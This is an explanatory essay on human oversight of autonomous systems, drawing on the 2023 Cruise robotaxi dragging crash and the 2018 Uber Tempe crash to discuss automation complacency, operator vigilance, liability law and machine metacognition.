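On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, waited at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what followed, and the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct it from the car's data. Koopman (2024) combined their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

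The light turned green and both cars set off. A pedestrian then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. The robotaxi's software predicted that she would be out of its lane by the time it arrived, and the car sped up from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was in the lane. She did leave the lane, as predicted. But California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected.

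She then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi was tracking both her and the Nissan, and their predicted paths crossed. Its software checked whether either might get in the robotaxi's way, but not whether they might hit each other. The Nissan struck her at 21.7 mph, and the robotaxi began to track her only intermittently.

The impact threw her into the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet in front of it. If the robotaxi had started to brake then, it would have narrowly avoided her. The software registered an unidentified object and gave the command to brake about half a second later. The car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath 1.78 seconds after hitting her.

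The software was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. It determined where the car had been hit from the struck object's last tracked position. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the resulting track placed her beside the car. The software therefore recorded a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't treat the car's position as a stopping place.

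The car started moving again 0.05 seconds after it stopped. It dragged her 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and stopped with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

### Why nothing raised the alarm

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the collision. The designers intended the car to pull over after a side impact if it was not in the outermost lane, and the car wrongly registered both conditions as true. Pulling over was meant to bring it to a minimal risk condition away from traffic, but it made the pedestrian's injuries much worse. A check that relied on the same tracking record and map would have repeated both errors.

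The car did have other evidence. One of its side cameras had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never identified them. Koopman (2024) writes in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that the software had apparently not been trained on pictures of legs protruding from under the car. The record also showed that a pedestrian a few feet away had just been hit by another car and had then vanished from the tracking. The software did not connect this with the object the car had run into.

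A monitor for mechanical problems ended the dragging. Her body resisted the car's movement, a wheel spun, and the mismatch between the wheel speeds put the car into a degraded state that made it stop. Otherwise, the manoeuvre might have continued for up to 100 feet. The monitor was useful even though its diagnosis was wrong, because the wheel speed measurements didn't depend on the tracking.

Cruise's remote assistants could not have prevented the dragging. They stepped in only when a car sent a request for help. This car sent one but did not wait for a response, and it was already pulling over when the assistants connected, within five seconds of the impact. Koopman argues that after such a collision a car should wait for remote confirmation before it moves, even if it blocks a lane. He suggests that Cruise may have made its cars pull over because it had been heavily criticized in public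 for cars that blocked traffic, though the investigation gives no reason for the rule.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, because a driver who expects a hazard needs 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react and about as long again to brake, and the pedestrian was in the lane for only 0.78 seconds. Koopman replies that a driver who had slowed for the crosswalk would have had more time. He also objects that Exponent switches standards, excusing the acceleration by the computer's confidence and the late braking by human reaction times. His objection is fair, but nobody can say whether a slower car would have missed her. There is no dispute about the dragging, since Exponent itself wrote that an alert human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without looking.

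Cruise did not point out the dragging when it met regulators the next day, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce.

### One error in every car

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists the defect in all 950 copies of the driving software it covers. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. That is rare for one car, but at that rate there would be roughly 3 to 27 such collisions over 270 million miles, the distance Waymo reports for its driverless cars up to June 2026.

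A thousand cars with the same software miss the same things, whereas human drivers would not all have made this mistake. In Exponent's analysis, some drivers would have seen the Nissan hit the pedestrian and braked, while others would have missed it because of glare or a roof pillar, or because they weren't expecting it.

Cars running the same software can all make the same mistake. Suppose that an unusual scene fools one human driver in a thousand. If a thousand people come across it, about one makes the mistake. If the scene instead has a one-in-a-thousand chance of fooling a particular version of the software, the expected number of mistakes among a thousand cars is still one, but usually there are none and occasionally there are a thousand. The contrast is less stark in practice because real cars come to a scene from different angles and at different speeds. It matters most in a common-cause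 failure, when one event affects many cars together. Koopman and Widen cite a group of robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco, reportedly because a concert crowd had overloaded the mobile network, although the concert was not on their street. Waymo's cars have since repeatedly passed stopped school buses, and many stalled during a San Francisco blackout.

Shared software also means that one repair can reach every car, whereas when a human driver learns from a crash, other drivers mostly don't. Cruise wrote an update that it said would have made the car stay where it was on 2 October. But an update can only fix an error that somebody has found, and this one was found only after a severe injury.

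### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

The crash record so far strongly favours driverless cars, or at least Waymo's, which have driven most of the miles in the published studies. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a 2024 study of insurance claims from Waymo's collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re. A 2025 Waymo study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* broke crashes down by type. The company's newest figures run to June 2026 and cover Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

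| Data | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Reduction for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims (2024) | 25.3 million | All drivers | 88% for property damage, 92% for bodily injury |
| Insurance claims (2024) | 25.3 million | Drivers of the newest cars | 86% for property damage, 90% for bodily injury |
| Crashes by type (2025) | 56.7 million | Human crash rates | 92% for injuries to pedestrians, 96% for injury crashes at intersections |
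| All crashes (to June 2026) | Over 270 million | Average human crash rates in the same areas | 82% for any injury, 95% for serious injury or worse |

The crash figures count every crash, regardless of fault. The 82% reduction means there were about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

These comparisons are open to criticism because Waymo produced or helped produce all of them. However, it has to report its crashes to NHTSA, and it publishes its data and methods. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers a partial check that doesn't need Waymo's mileage. It compares the mix of crash types among all companies that report driverless crashes with the mix among human drivers. Its results fit the 2025 study's finding that crashes at intersections fell most, but the mix of crash types can't show whether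 the overall crash rate per mile is high or low.

Another criticism is that the benchmark of an average human driver includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and people in old cars without automatic braking. The comparison with the newest cars addresses the old cars, and it barely changes the result. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objections that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped, and that the worst crashes are rare. In Waymo's figures to March 2026, a 94% reduction in serious-injury crashes meant 47 fewer, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 50. Deaths are rarer still, so the data provide much less evidence about them. Waymo's results also don't transfer to another company's software. Cruise had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian before the October collision.

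None of these studies compares autonomy with remote control. The human drivers in the benchmark sat in their own cars, with a full view and no latency. Waymo's cars can call on remote assistants, so the figures describe the software together with its human support. A comparable record for remote driving would require far more miles than the public data contain. The Las Vegas trainees whom Hans and Adamy followed drove about 8,900 miles. Ordinary drivers would have about 0.03 injury crashes over that distance at the human rate implied by Waymo's figures, so even a record with no crashes would be almost no evidence that remote driving is as safe.

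### When nobody enforces the limits

Koopman and Widen argue that a low crash rate isn't enough to make a driverless car acceptably safe, and that the standard definitions of safety need to change. The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm. It covers harm from malfunctions, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, adds harm from the limits of the technology and gaps in its specification. In practice, engineers judge a system against the conditions it was designed for and rely on a person to keep it within them. A pilot, for example, is supposed to stay out of extreme weather.

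Without that person, the system has to enforce its own operating domain. It must refuse trips that would take it outside that domain and respond acceptably if an unforecast downpour puts it outside anyway. Showing that a car is safe within its domain is therefore not enough to show that it is safe.

Without a human driver, the car itself must also obey the law, make way for fire engines and handle situations its designers did not foresee. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep encountering situations they are not prepared for as the company expands to 15 US cities. San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis by August 2023. Crash statistics leave out many such incidents, in which a car stops to avoid a crash and then blocks an emergency vehicle.

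Koopman and Widen propose defining safety as meeting a set of constraints throughout a system's life. One constraint would usually be a sufficiently low overall risk. Another might require a car to clear the lane whenever a fire engine is nearby with its siren on, regardless of the software's estimate of the collision risk. Constraints could also rule out some ways of lowering average risk, such as their extreme example of a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed.

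A constraint can itself lead to deaths. Koopman and Widen accept that some constraints might reduce a system's net benefits, and possibly even its net safety. If Waymo's figures are roughly right, rules that kept its cars off the road would lead to more injuries, including among pedestrians, whose injuries fell by about as much as other people's. Koopman and Widen's example still explains why a regulator should ask for results by type of victim as well as the total, though on these figures it doesn't describe what has happened. They also concede that designers can't assess every such risk in advance, which leaves open who should choose the constraints and when the list is long enough.

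Their point about limits holds whichever constraints society chooses, but it is harder to put into practice than it may sound. As far as the published reports show, the Cruise car never left its operating domain in the ordinary sense. It was on a mapped city street, below the speed limit, in a city where it had permission to drive. A check of place, weather and speed would have found nothing wrong, because none of these covers the event the designers had failed to foresee, a pedestrian being thrown from one lane into the next.

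## What can a human operator be relied on to do in each?

When designers fail to foresee an event, as Cruise's did, a human operator is usually expected to step in. How well the operator can do so depends on the job. A remote driver, a safety driver who watches a car drive itself and an office worker who responds to a car's requests for help all count as operators, but they see different things and have very different amounts of time to act.

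### Four jobs

A controller steers the machine from moment to moment. A supervisor watches an autonomous machine and may intervene. An adviser, such as a remote assistant, responds when the machine sends a request for help. Designers and fleet managers act only before or after a trip, when they write the rules, choose the routes and study what went wrong.

| Job | What the person must perceive | How fast they must act | If they do nothing |
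|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | The scene around the machine, all the time | Within a second or two, less the latency | Nobody is in control, and the machine needs a fallback such as stopping |
| Supervisor | The scene, and whether the machine is about to mishandle it | Before the error becomes irreversible, often a few seconds on a road | The machine carries out its error |
| Adviser | The answer to one question, from a view they have only just opened | Seconds to minutes, if the machine waits safely | The machine stays stopped and may block the way |
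| Designer or fleet manager | Patterns across many trips | Hours to months | The same error recurs in every machine |

The last column matters because every operator will eventually be distracted, ill or cut off. There is little danger if an adviser doesn't answer, as long as the car stays where it is, but a supervisor's failure to respond is more dangerous because an autonomous car keeps driving unless someone intervenes.

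Koopman warned that an autonomous car that misinterprets its situation may never send a request for help to its remote adviser. When an adviser does receive a request, they have to work out in seconds what led up to it.

Controllers have the most physically demanding job, but the work keeps their attention on the road. Supervisors are harder to rely on because they have less to do.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

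*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation. It is mainly about chemical plants and power stations, where computers had taken over routine control and left operators to handle abnormal conditions.

The argument starts with designers, who automate because people seem slow and unreliable. But designers can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator keeps the remaining tasks, which tend to be the hardest, and gets a new duty to watch the computer and take over if it fails.

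Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced plant operators moved a process smoothly to a new setting in a few actions, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only watched for months may control the process like a beginner. Something has usually gone wrong by the time they take over, and they may be unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own clumsiness.

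Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture, but a supervisor who has to act at once must start without it.

The computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. An operator monitoring it therefore cannot check each decision as it is made, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automation may also compensate for a developing fault, hiding it from the operator until compensation is no longer possible.

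Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's studies, and later evidence supports it only in part. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Bainbridge may therefore have been right to worry about operators' knowledge but too worried about their manual skills.

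The skills problem is much smaller under remote control. The trainees whom Hans and Adamy followed in Las Vegas needed fewer interventions as they gained experience, because they were driving. A supervisor of an autonomous system can work for a year without practising how to intervene, which is the purpose of the job.

### Vigilance

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this by having people watch a pointer that jumped one step around a plain clock face every second. Twelve times each half hour, it jumped two steps, and the watcher had to press a key. In a two-hour session, watchers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, about 26% in the second, and only slightly more after that.

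Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, claims that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. This slightly overstates the problem, since Mackworth's watchers still caught nearly three quarters of the signals at the end of the session. But a supervisor who misses one emergency in four is a weak safeguard. Road emergencies are also far rarer than Mackworth's signals, which came 24 times an hour, and they don't all look alike.

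Bainbridge's remedy is to have an automatic alarm do the monitoring, but someone must still notice when the alarm stops working. The traditional practice of making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they will notice, because people can copy numbers without registering what they are.

### Complacency

Vigilance declines because watching is tiring and dull. Complacency is a different problem, in which people check a system too little because it has been working well.

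Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh showed the effect in 1993. Participants in their study steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They were also supposed to catch any faults the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants caught about 82% of the missed faults when reliability varied and about 33% when it was constant. The difference had appeared after 20 minutes.

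In a second experiment, the participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught most of the faults whether or not the reliability varied. So complacency depends on other work competing for attention, which is a reason not to give supervisors extra duties during quiet periods.

Bainbridge had already rejected the remedy this experiment seems to suggest, which is to make the machine fail more often so that people keep checking. She reasoned that operators would stop trusting the system.

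Other research found that people detect fewer failures when failures are rare. A car's safety driver may therefore get worse at catching errors as the car gets better, but the two together can still become safer. Suppose that a car makes a serious error once every 100 hours and its driver catches 80% of them, so that one gets through every 500 hours. If engineers make the car ten times as reliable but the driver relaxes and catches only 30%, one error gets through about every 1,400 hours. The pair is then nearly three times as safe, rather than ten times, and most of the protection comes from the car.

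### Takeover time

In some systems, the person doesn't have to notice the problem. At SAE Level 3, the car signals the driver to take over, so the main concern is how long the driver needs to do so.

In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 people travelled along a motorway at 70 mph in an automated car that occasionally prompted them to take over in non-emergency conditions. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds after watching the road and 6.1 seconds after reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds. At 70 mph, the car covers about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and 800 metres in 26, so a designer who plans for the typical driver will leave many others without enough time.

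Some sources give much larger figures. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reports, from a 2019 review, that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take control. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) states that observing, understanding and acting correctly in a crisis can take ten minutes.

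The figures differ because they measure different things. Eriksson and Stanton timed how soon drivers resumed control, which a driver can do with only a vague idea of the traffic and before knowing which way to steer. The 27 seconds is the time for attention to recover, and the ten minutes is the time for working out what has gone wrong in something as complicated as an oil installation.

Bainbridge concluded in 1983 that if a failure develops within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they shouldn't build the plant.

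### Tempe: a supervisor who did not intervene in time

Uber's test cars in Arizona did not follow that principle and relied mainly on the safety operator in the driver's seat for protection in an emergency. The software waited one second before taking emergency action, partly to let the operator take over, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. If the hardest braking the software allowed still couldn't prevent the crash after that second, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently.

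The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the operator did on the night of 18 March 2018. Her phone lay at the bottom of the centre console with a video-streaming app playing, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. About six seconds before the impact, she looked down again for about five seconds, during which the SUV covered nearly 100 metres. The car's alert came 0.2 seconds before it hit Elaine Herzberg, and the operator began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the impact.

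The investigators also calculated how much time an attentive operator would have had to react. The SUV came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 74 metres away, with Herzberg already in the next lane and the street lit well enough to see her. It needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph, so the operator had a little under two seconds to see Herzberg, recognise the danger and start braking. If she had spotted Herzberg as early as the sensors did, she would have had about 3.5 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

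That conclusion is reasonable, but the operator would have had less than the full two seconds to act. Uber expected operators to intervene only if a collision was imminent, so an attentive operator, unlike an ordinary driver, would first have had to decide that the car was not about to brake by itself.

An alert at the start of the one-second delay, 1.2 seconds before the impact, would have come too late for anyone to stop the car. Full automatic braking at that moment would have cut the car's speed by at least half, according to a rough calculation from the NTSB's braking figures. The SUV had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving because Volvo's radar might have interfered with Uber's. In a British reconstruction, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy pedestrian or slowed considerably before hitting it.

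The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The label fits only partly, because the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, less than the half hour after which Bainbridge expected attention to fail, and she had chosen to stream a programme rather than drifting off while trying to watch the road. But people are more likely to make that choice when the car has handled the road many times without trouble, and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

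Uber had also made the job harder. Until about five months before the crash, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a computer. The company then gave both tasks to one operator, who occasionally had to look away from the road to use a tablet. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors said they rarely looked at the recordings. After the crash, Uber went back to two people and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

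### How many machines can one person serve?

A supervisor in the driver's seat serves one car. Much of the economic case for autonomy depends on one person serving many, and researchers on robot teams, among them Michael Goodrich and Dan Olsen, developed a simple formula in the early 2000s for how many. They called the number fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to correct the problem. Suppose a drone can inspect power lines for nine minutes by itself and then needs one minute of help. While it works alone, the operator can help nine other drones for a minute each, so the fan-out, the number of drones one operator can handle, is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10.

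Under remote control the neglect time is close to zero, so the fan-out is one. A remotely driven car therefore saves labour only when it is parked and the driver can switch to another.

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the drones call for help one at a time. Real machines call at irregular times, and often together. If the times between calls and the lengths of calls vary randomly around the averages in the example, about 78% of calls from ten drones come in while the operator is busy, and the average wait is two minutes. With five drones, the figures are 39% and about half a minute. A hovering drone can usually wait that long. A car stopped across a junction is already obstructing traffic, and one that needs help within two seconds shouldn't be assigned to the operator at all.

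Besides waiting for a free operator, a machine may have to wait for the operator to notice that it needs attention and to recall what it was doing. When Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added these delays to the model in 2008, in a simulation of one person in charge of several military drones, the number of drones that person was predicted to handle fell by up to 67%. Most of the drop came from operators losing track of the situation. The number still fell by 36% when the drones were automated enough to need an operator only for exceptions.

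The formula doesn't work for common-cause failures because it assumes that each machine needs help independently of the others. A power cut or a software fault can make every car in a city request help within the same minute, and no realistic number of operators can answer them all.

### What people still do better

People are bad at watching for rare situations and at acting within a second or two of being surprised. But none of these results shows that they are bad at judging situations, and they still have real advantages when they have time.

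People can make sense of events that no one prepared them for. Exponent noted that an alert driver in the Cruise car's place would have looked before driving on. This requires general knowledge rather than special driving skill, because the driver only has to realize that a person who has just been thrown in front of the car is probably still there.

Johnsen and Park attribute such failures to weaknesses in AI that the US National Academies listed in 2021. AI was brittle outside its training conditions, had trouble recognising objects in cluttered scenes, carried hidden biases from its data and did not understand cause and effect. Parts of the list are now out of date. The strongest AI models reason about causes quite well, though a car that has to brake in half a second can't use a model that reasons for several seconds. Brittleness still seems to be a problem, judging by how often driverless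 cars meet scenes they aren't prepared for.

Experience also matters. Saghafian and colleagues describe a study of remote ship monitoring in which skilled operators were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions and at managing emergencies with several alarms. Restraint is part of the job because an unnecessary intervention can itself cause an accident.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, argues more broadly that the variability of human behaviour is an indispensable asset, though engineers often treat it as a source of error. Without it, few of the usual remedies for human error would work. A written procedure, for example, works only because people adapt it to cases its writer didn't think of. This is true, but the operator in Tempe also departed from procedure, and variability helps when the person is engaged and has time to think.

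People also decide what the machine is for. Whether a stuck car should cross a solid line, or a drone should turn back when someone objects to its camera, depends partly on what other people will accept. A person has to choose the answer and be ready to defend it, even if a computer can apply it.

### Intervention or "meaningful human control"?

Researchers disagree about what human oversight should mean. Saghafian and colleagues define it as operators supervising, monitoring and intervening. Under this definition, an operator must understand what the system is doing and have enough power to change it.

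Johnsen and Park argue that "meaningful human control" is the more useful idea because it covers design, staffing, training and learning from accidents as well as the moment of intervention. They define it as the ability of a whole system, including its people and organisation, to be under human control so as to avoid accidents, within the limits of human ability.

The term comes from the debate on weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) credits the campaign group Article 36 with introducing it in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and says it soon became central to talks at the United Nations. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a theoretical basis with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for and against an action. The tracing condition requires that its behaviour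 can be traced to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it. That person may be a designer and need not be present.

The two approaches lead to different conclusions about Tempe. The operator could see the road, had a steering wheel and a brake, and knew she was supposed to use them. Someone who counts the means of intervention would conclude that Uber had provided oversight and that she had failed to exercise it. But the system failed the tracking condition regardless of what she did, because the software had no way to expect a person crossing away from a crosswalk, even though everyone involved would have agreed that the car should not hit one. The tracing condition was also poorly met, since the engineers who understood the software were not responsible for the operator's alertness, and the operator had no influence over the software.

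A computer triggers automatic emergency braking in a tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to intervene, but the system can still be under meaningful human control if its designers understand it and it does what drivers would want.

Critics say meaningful human control is vague. Liu and Xu acknowledge that it has no generally accepted definition, that it is not yet part of international humanitarian law, and that the United States has called it subjective. A company could claim that almost any machine is under meaningful human control because its designers were careful. Johnsen and Park's definition has this weakness, because an inspector can't tell from "within the limits of human ability" what to measure.

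Intervention is much easier to test. An inspector can put ordinary operators in a simulator, stage a failure without warning and count how many stop it in time. If most succeed, a company can rely on intervention as a safeguard. If most fail, calling the person an overseer doesn't make the system safe, so the design has to. Meaningful human control is then more useful, as a set of questions about who made the design decisions and whether they understood them.

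### Who answers for the harm?

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that this division of work can make the human operator a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator can absorb the blame for an accident in a system that they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, where automation had shaped what the operators could see and practise, but much of the public blame fell on them.

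Saghafian and colleagues similarly argue that operators overseeing systems in general remain responsible for the consequences, even as they become less involved and understand less.

The criminal case over Tempe largely followed this pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. Yet the NTSB had found that the company assessed its risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about their complacency.

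Some of the blame still belonged to the operator, who had a clear view, a working brake and a rule against using her phone. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone doesn't clear her of that share, since it covers only blame that belongs elsewhere. But it does explain why establishing her guilt resolved so little. Another operator with the same tablet and a camera that nobody monitored would have been under the same temptation.

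Civil liability can avoid part of this problem by making a company pay for harm whether or not anyone was at fault. The injured person then doesn't have to prove who made the mistake, and the company has a reason to fix whatever caused the harm.

### The law in December 2026

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override it, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

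Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This may not achieve much, because a 2010 research review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The article's more general requirement that oversight be effective is more valuable if regulators test whether it is met.

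Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

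Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to most of the machines discussed here. Annex I divides regulated products into two sections, and only products in Section A fall under the act's full requirements. Medical devices are in Section A, so a high-risk surgical robot will have to comply. Cars, unmanned aircraft and railways are in Section B, where the sector's own laws govern safety and only a few articles of the AI Act apply. The amending regulation also moved machinery to Section B, but it obliges the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

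Germany has separate rules for autonomous and remotely driven cars. Its Road Traffic Act, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, lets cars with an autonomous driving function operate without a driver in defined areas. According to the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2024), a draft of the later remote-driving rules, these provisions took effect on 28 July 2021, and a detailed regulation completed them on 1 July 2022.

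Each such car needs a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off its autonomous function and approve manoeuvres it proposes. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it proposes a manoeuvre and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The car must still refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, and go to a minimal risk condition instead. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously, so the job doesn't depend on staying vigilant for hours.

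Remote driving in Germany has come under the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), which the transport ministry issued in July 2025, since that December. *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, explains that the company operating the remote-driving system counts as the vehicle's keeper and must pay for accidents even if it was not at fault. The law treats the remote driver like a driver in the car, who is liable unless they can show that they were not at fault. The permit can also limit speed, weather and hours, or require extra staff at the control station. These rules prevent the company from passing the whole cost of an accident to its employee, but they don't remove the moral crumple zone, since a remote driver can still face blame for a picture that arrived late.

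California has regulated remote staff since 2018, when its Department of Motor Vehicles first allowed tests of cars with no one in the driver's seat. Companies had to maintain a communication link between the car and a remote operator, train that operator and make sure they held the right class of driving licence. The department has since revised its rules to cover remote drivers and remote assistants as separate roles.

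From 1 July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, a state law of 2024, also requires manufacturers to staff a telephone line for the emergency services at all times and to fit their cars with a voice link, so that a firefighter standing beside a car can speak to a person who can help move it. Under the same law, if a car commits a traffic offence with nobody driving, a police officer sends the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, because the officer can't ticket the car and the remote assistant wasn't driving it.

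## What is machine metacognition, and what is it meant to add?

Neither Uber's test car in Tempe nor the Cruise robotaxi gave anyone a useful warning that its software had misjudged the scene. Machine metacognition is one proposed remedy. A machine with it monitors its own reasoning while running and changes its behavior when that reasoning looks likely to be wrong.

### Two levels of thought

The term "metacognition" comes from psychology. John Flavell, who studied how children learn, popularized it in the 1970s to describe people's knowledge and monitoring of their own thinking. Students use metacognition when they reach the end of a page, notice that they haven't taken in any of it, and read it again.

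In 1990 Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens proposed a structure for metacognition that engineers later borrowed. They divided thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which keeps a model of the object level. The meta level monitors the object level by receiving information about how the task is going, and controls it by sending back instructions. When a student reads, the reading happens at the object level, noticing that they haven't understood anything is monitoring, and deciding to reread is control.

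Monitoring can work without identifying the mistake. As Shakarian explains in *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (2026), people often rely on quick cues that come without explanation, such as a feeling that an answer is right. A weak feeling can prompt slower, more careful thought. The cue itself takes little effort, and it only has to show when careful thought is worth the extra effort.

In the Tempe crash, Uber's software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg at the object level. A meta level could have tracked those changes. If an object changes class several times in a few seconds, its predicted path is unreliable whatever the object is, so the meta level could have slowed the car. A flag within three seconds of the first detection would have left the car enough time to stop. This monitor is easy to design in hindsight, though. The software may also have reclassified many harmless objects,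 and a car that braked for all of them would be a hazard.

### From psychology to computing

*A Review of Recent Research in Metareasoning* (2007) gives a general definition of metacognition for computers. A component X monitors and controls another component Y if information about Y's state flows to X and control information flows from X to Y. The relationship is metacognitive if Y does cognitive work, such as planning a route. This definition is broad enough to include a self-monitor that is usually wrong.

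Michael Cox, a computer scientist who traced the history of the subject in 2005, treats metacognition as a control loop applied to reasoning. In an ordinary control loop, a robot perceives the world, decides what to do and acts. In the metacognitive loop, it reads a record of its own reasoning, decides whether that reasoning is going well, and adjusts it. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) describes software that stores its reasoning steps explicitly so that a second process can examine them. Other programs have used such records to break out of endless loops or to find which step caused a failure.

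Researchers have never agreed on what metacognition includes. The introduction to *Metareasoning*, a collection of research on the topic, quotes the psychologist Ann Brown's description of metacognition research as a "many-headed monster of obscure parentage".

Much of the work in computing has aimed to save effort rather than to prevent accidents. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, express this aim as a quantity to minimise:

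average of (error + α × cost of the chosen mode) + β × complexity of the controller

For each input, a metacognitive controller chooses a mode, such as a fast model or a slow one. The weight α sets how heavily computation counts relative to errors, and β does the same for the controller's own complexity.

Suppose that a fast recogniser takes 1 unit of computing time per picture and gets 50 pictures in 1,000 wrong, while a slow one takes 10 units and gets 10 wrong. A monitor that takes half a unit per picture sends 100 doubtful pictures to the slow recogniser, including 40 of the 50 that the fast one got wrong. If the slow recogniser gets 10 of those 100 wrong, the whole system makes 20 errors in 2,500 units, whereas using the slow recogniser on every picture would produce 10 errors in 10,000 units. This is a good trade-off for sorting holiday photographs, but the 10 errors that the monitor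 never flagged matter much more in a car.

### Self-aware machines

Bellman and colleagues applied these ideas to cyber-physical systems in 2020. They ask what will happen if a machine keeps working as designed in conditions nobody anticipated, as well as the usual engineering question of what will happen if it malfunctions in anticipated conditions. The Cruise car was working as designed in unanticipated conditions when it pulled over with a pedestrian underneath.

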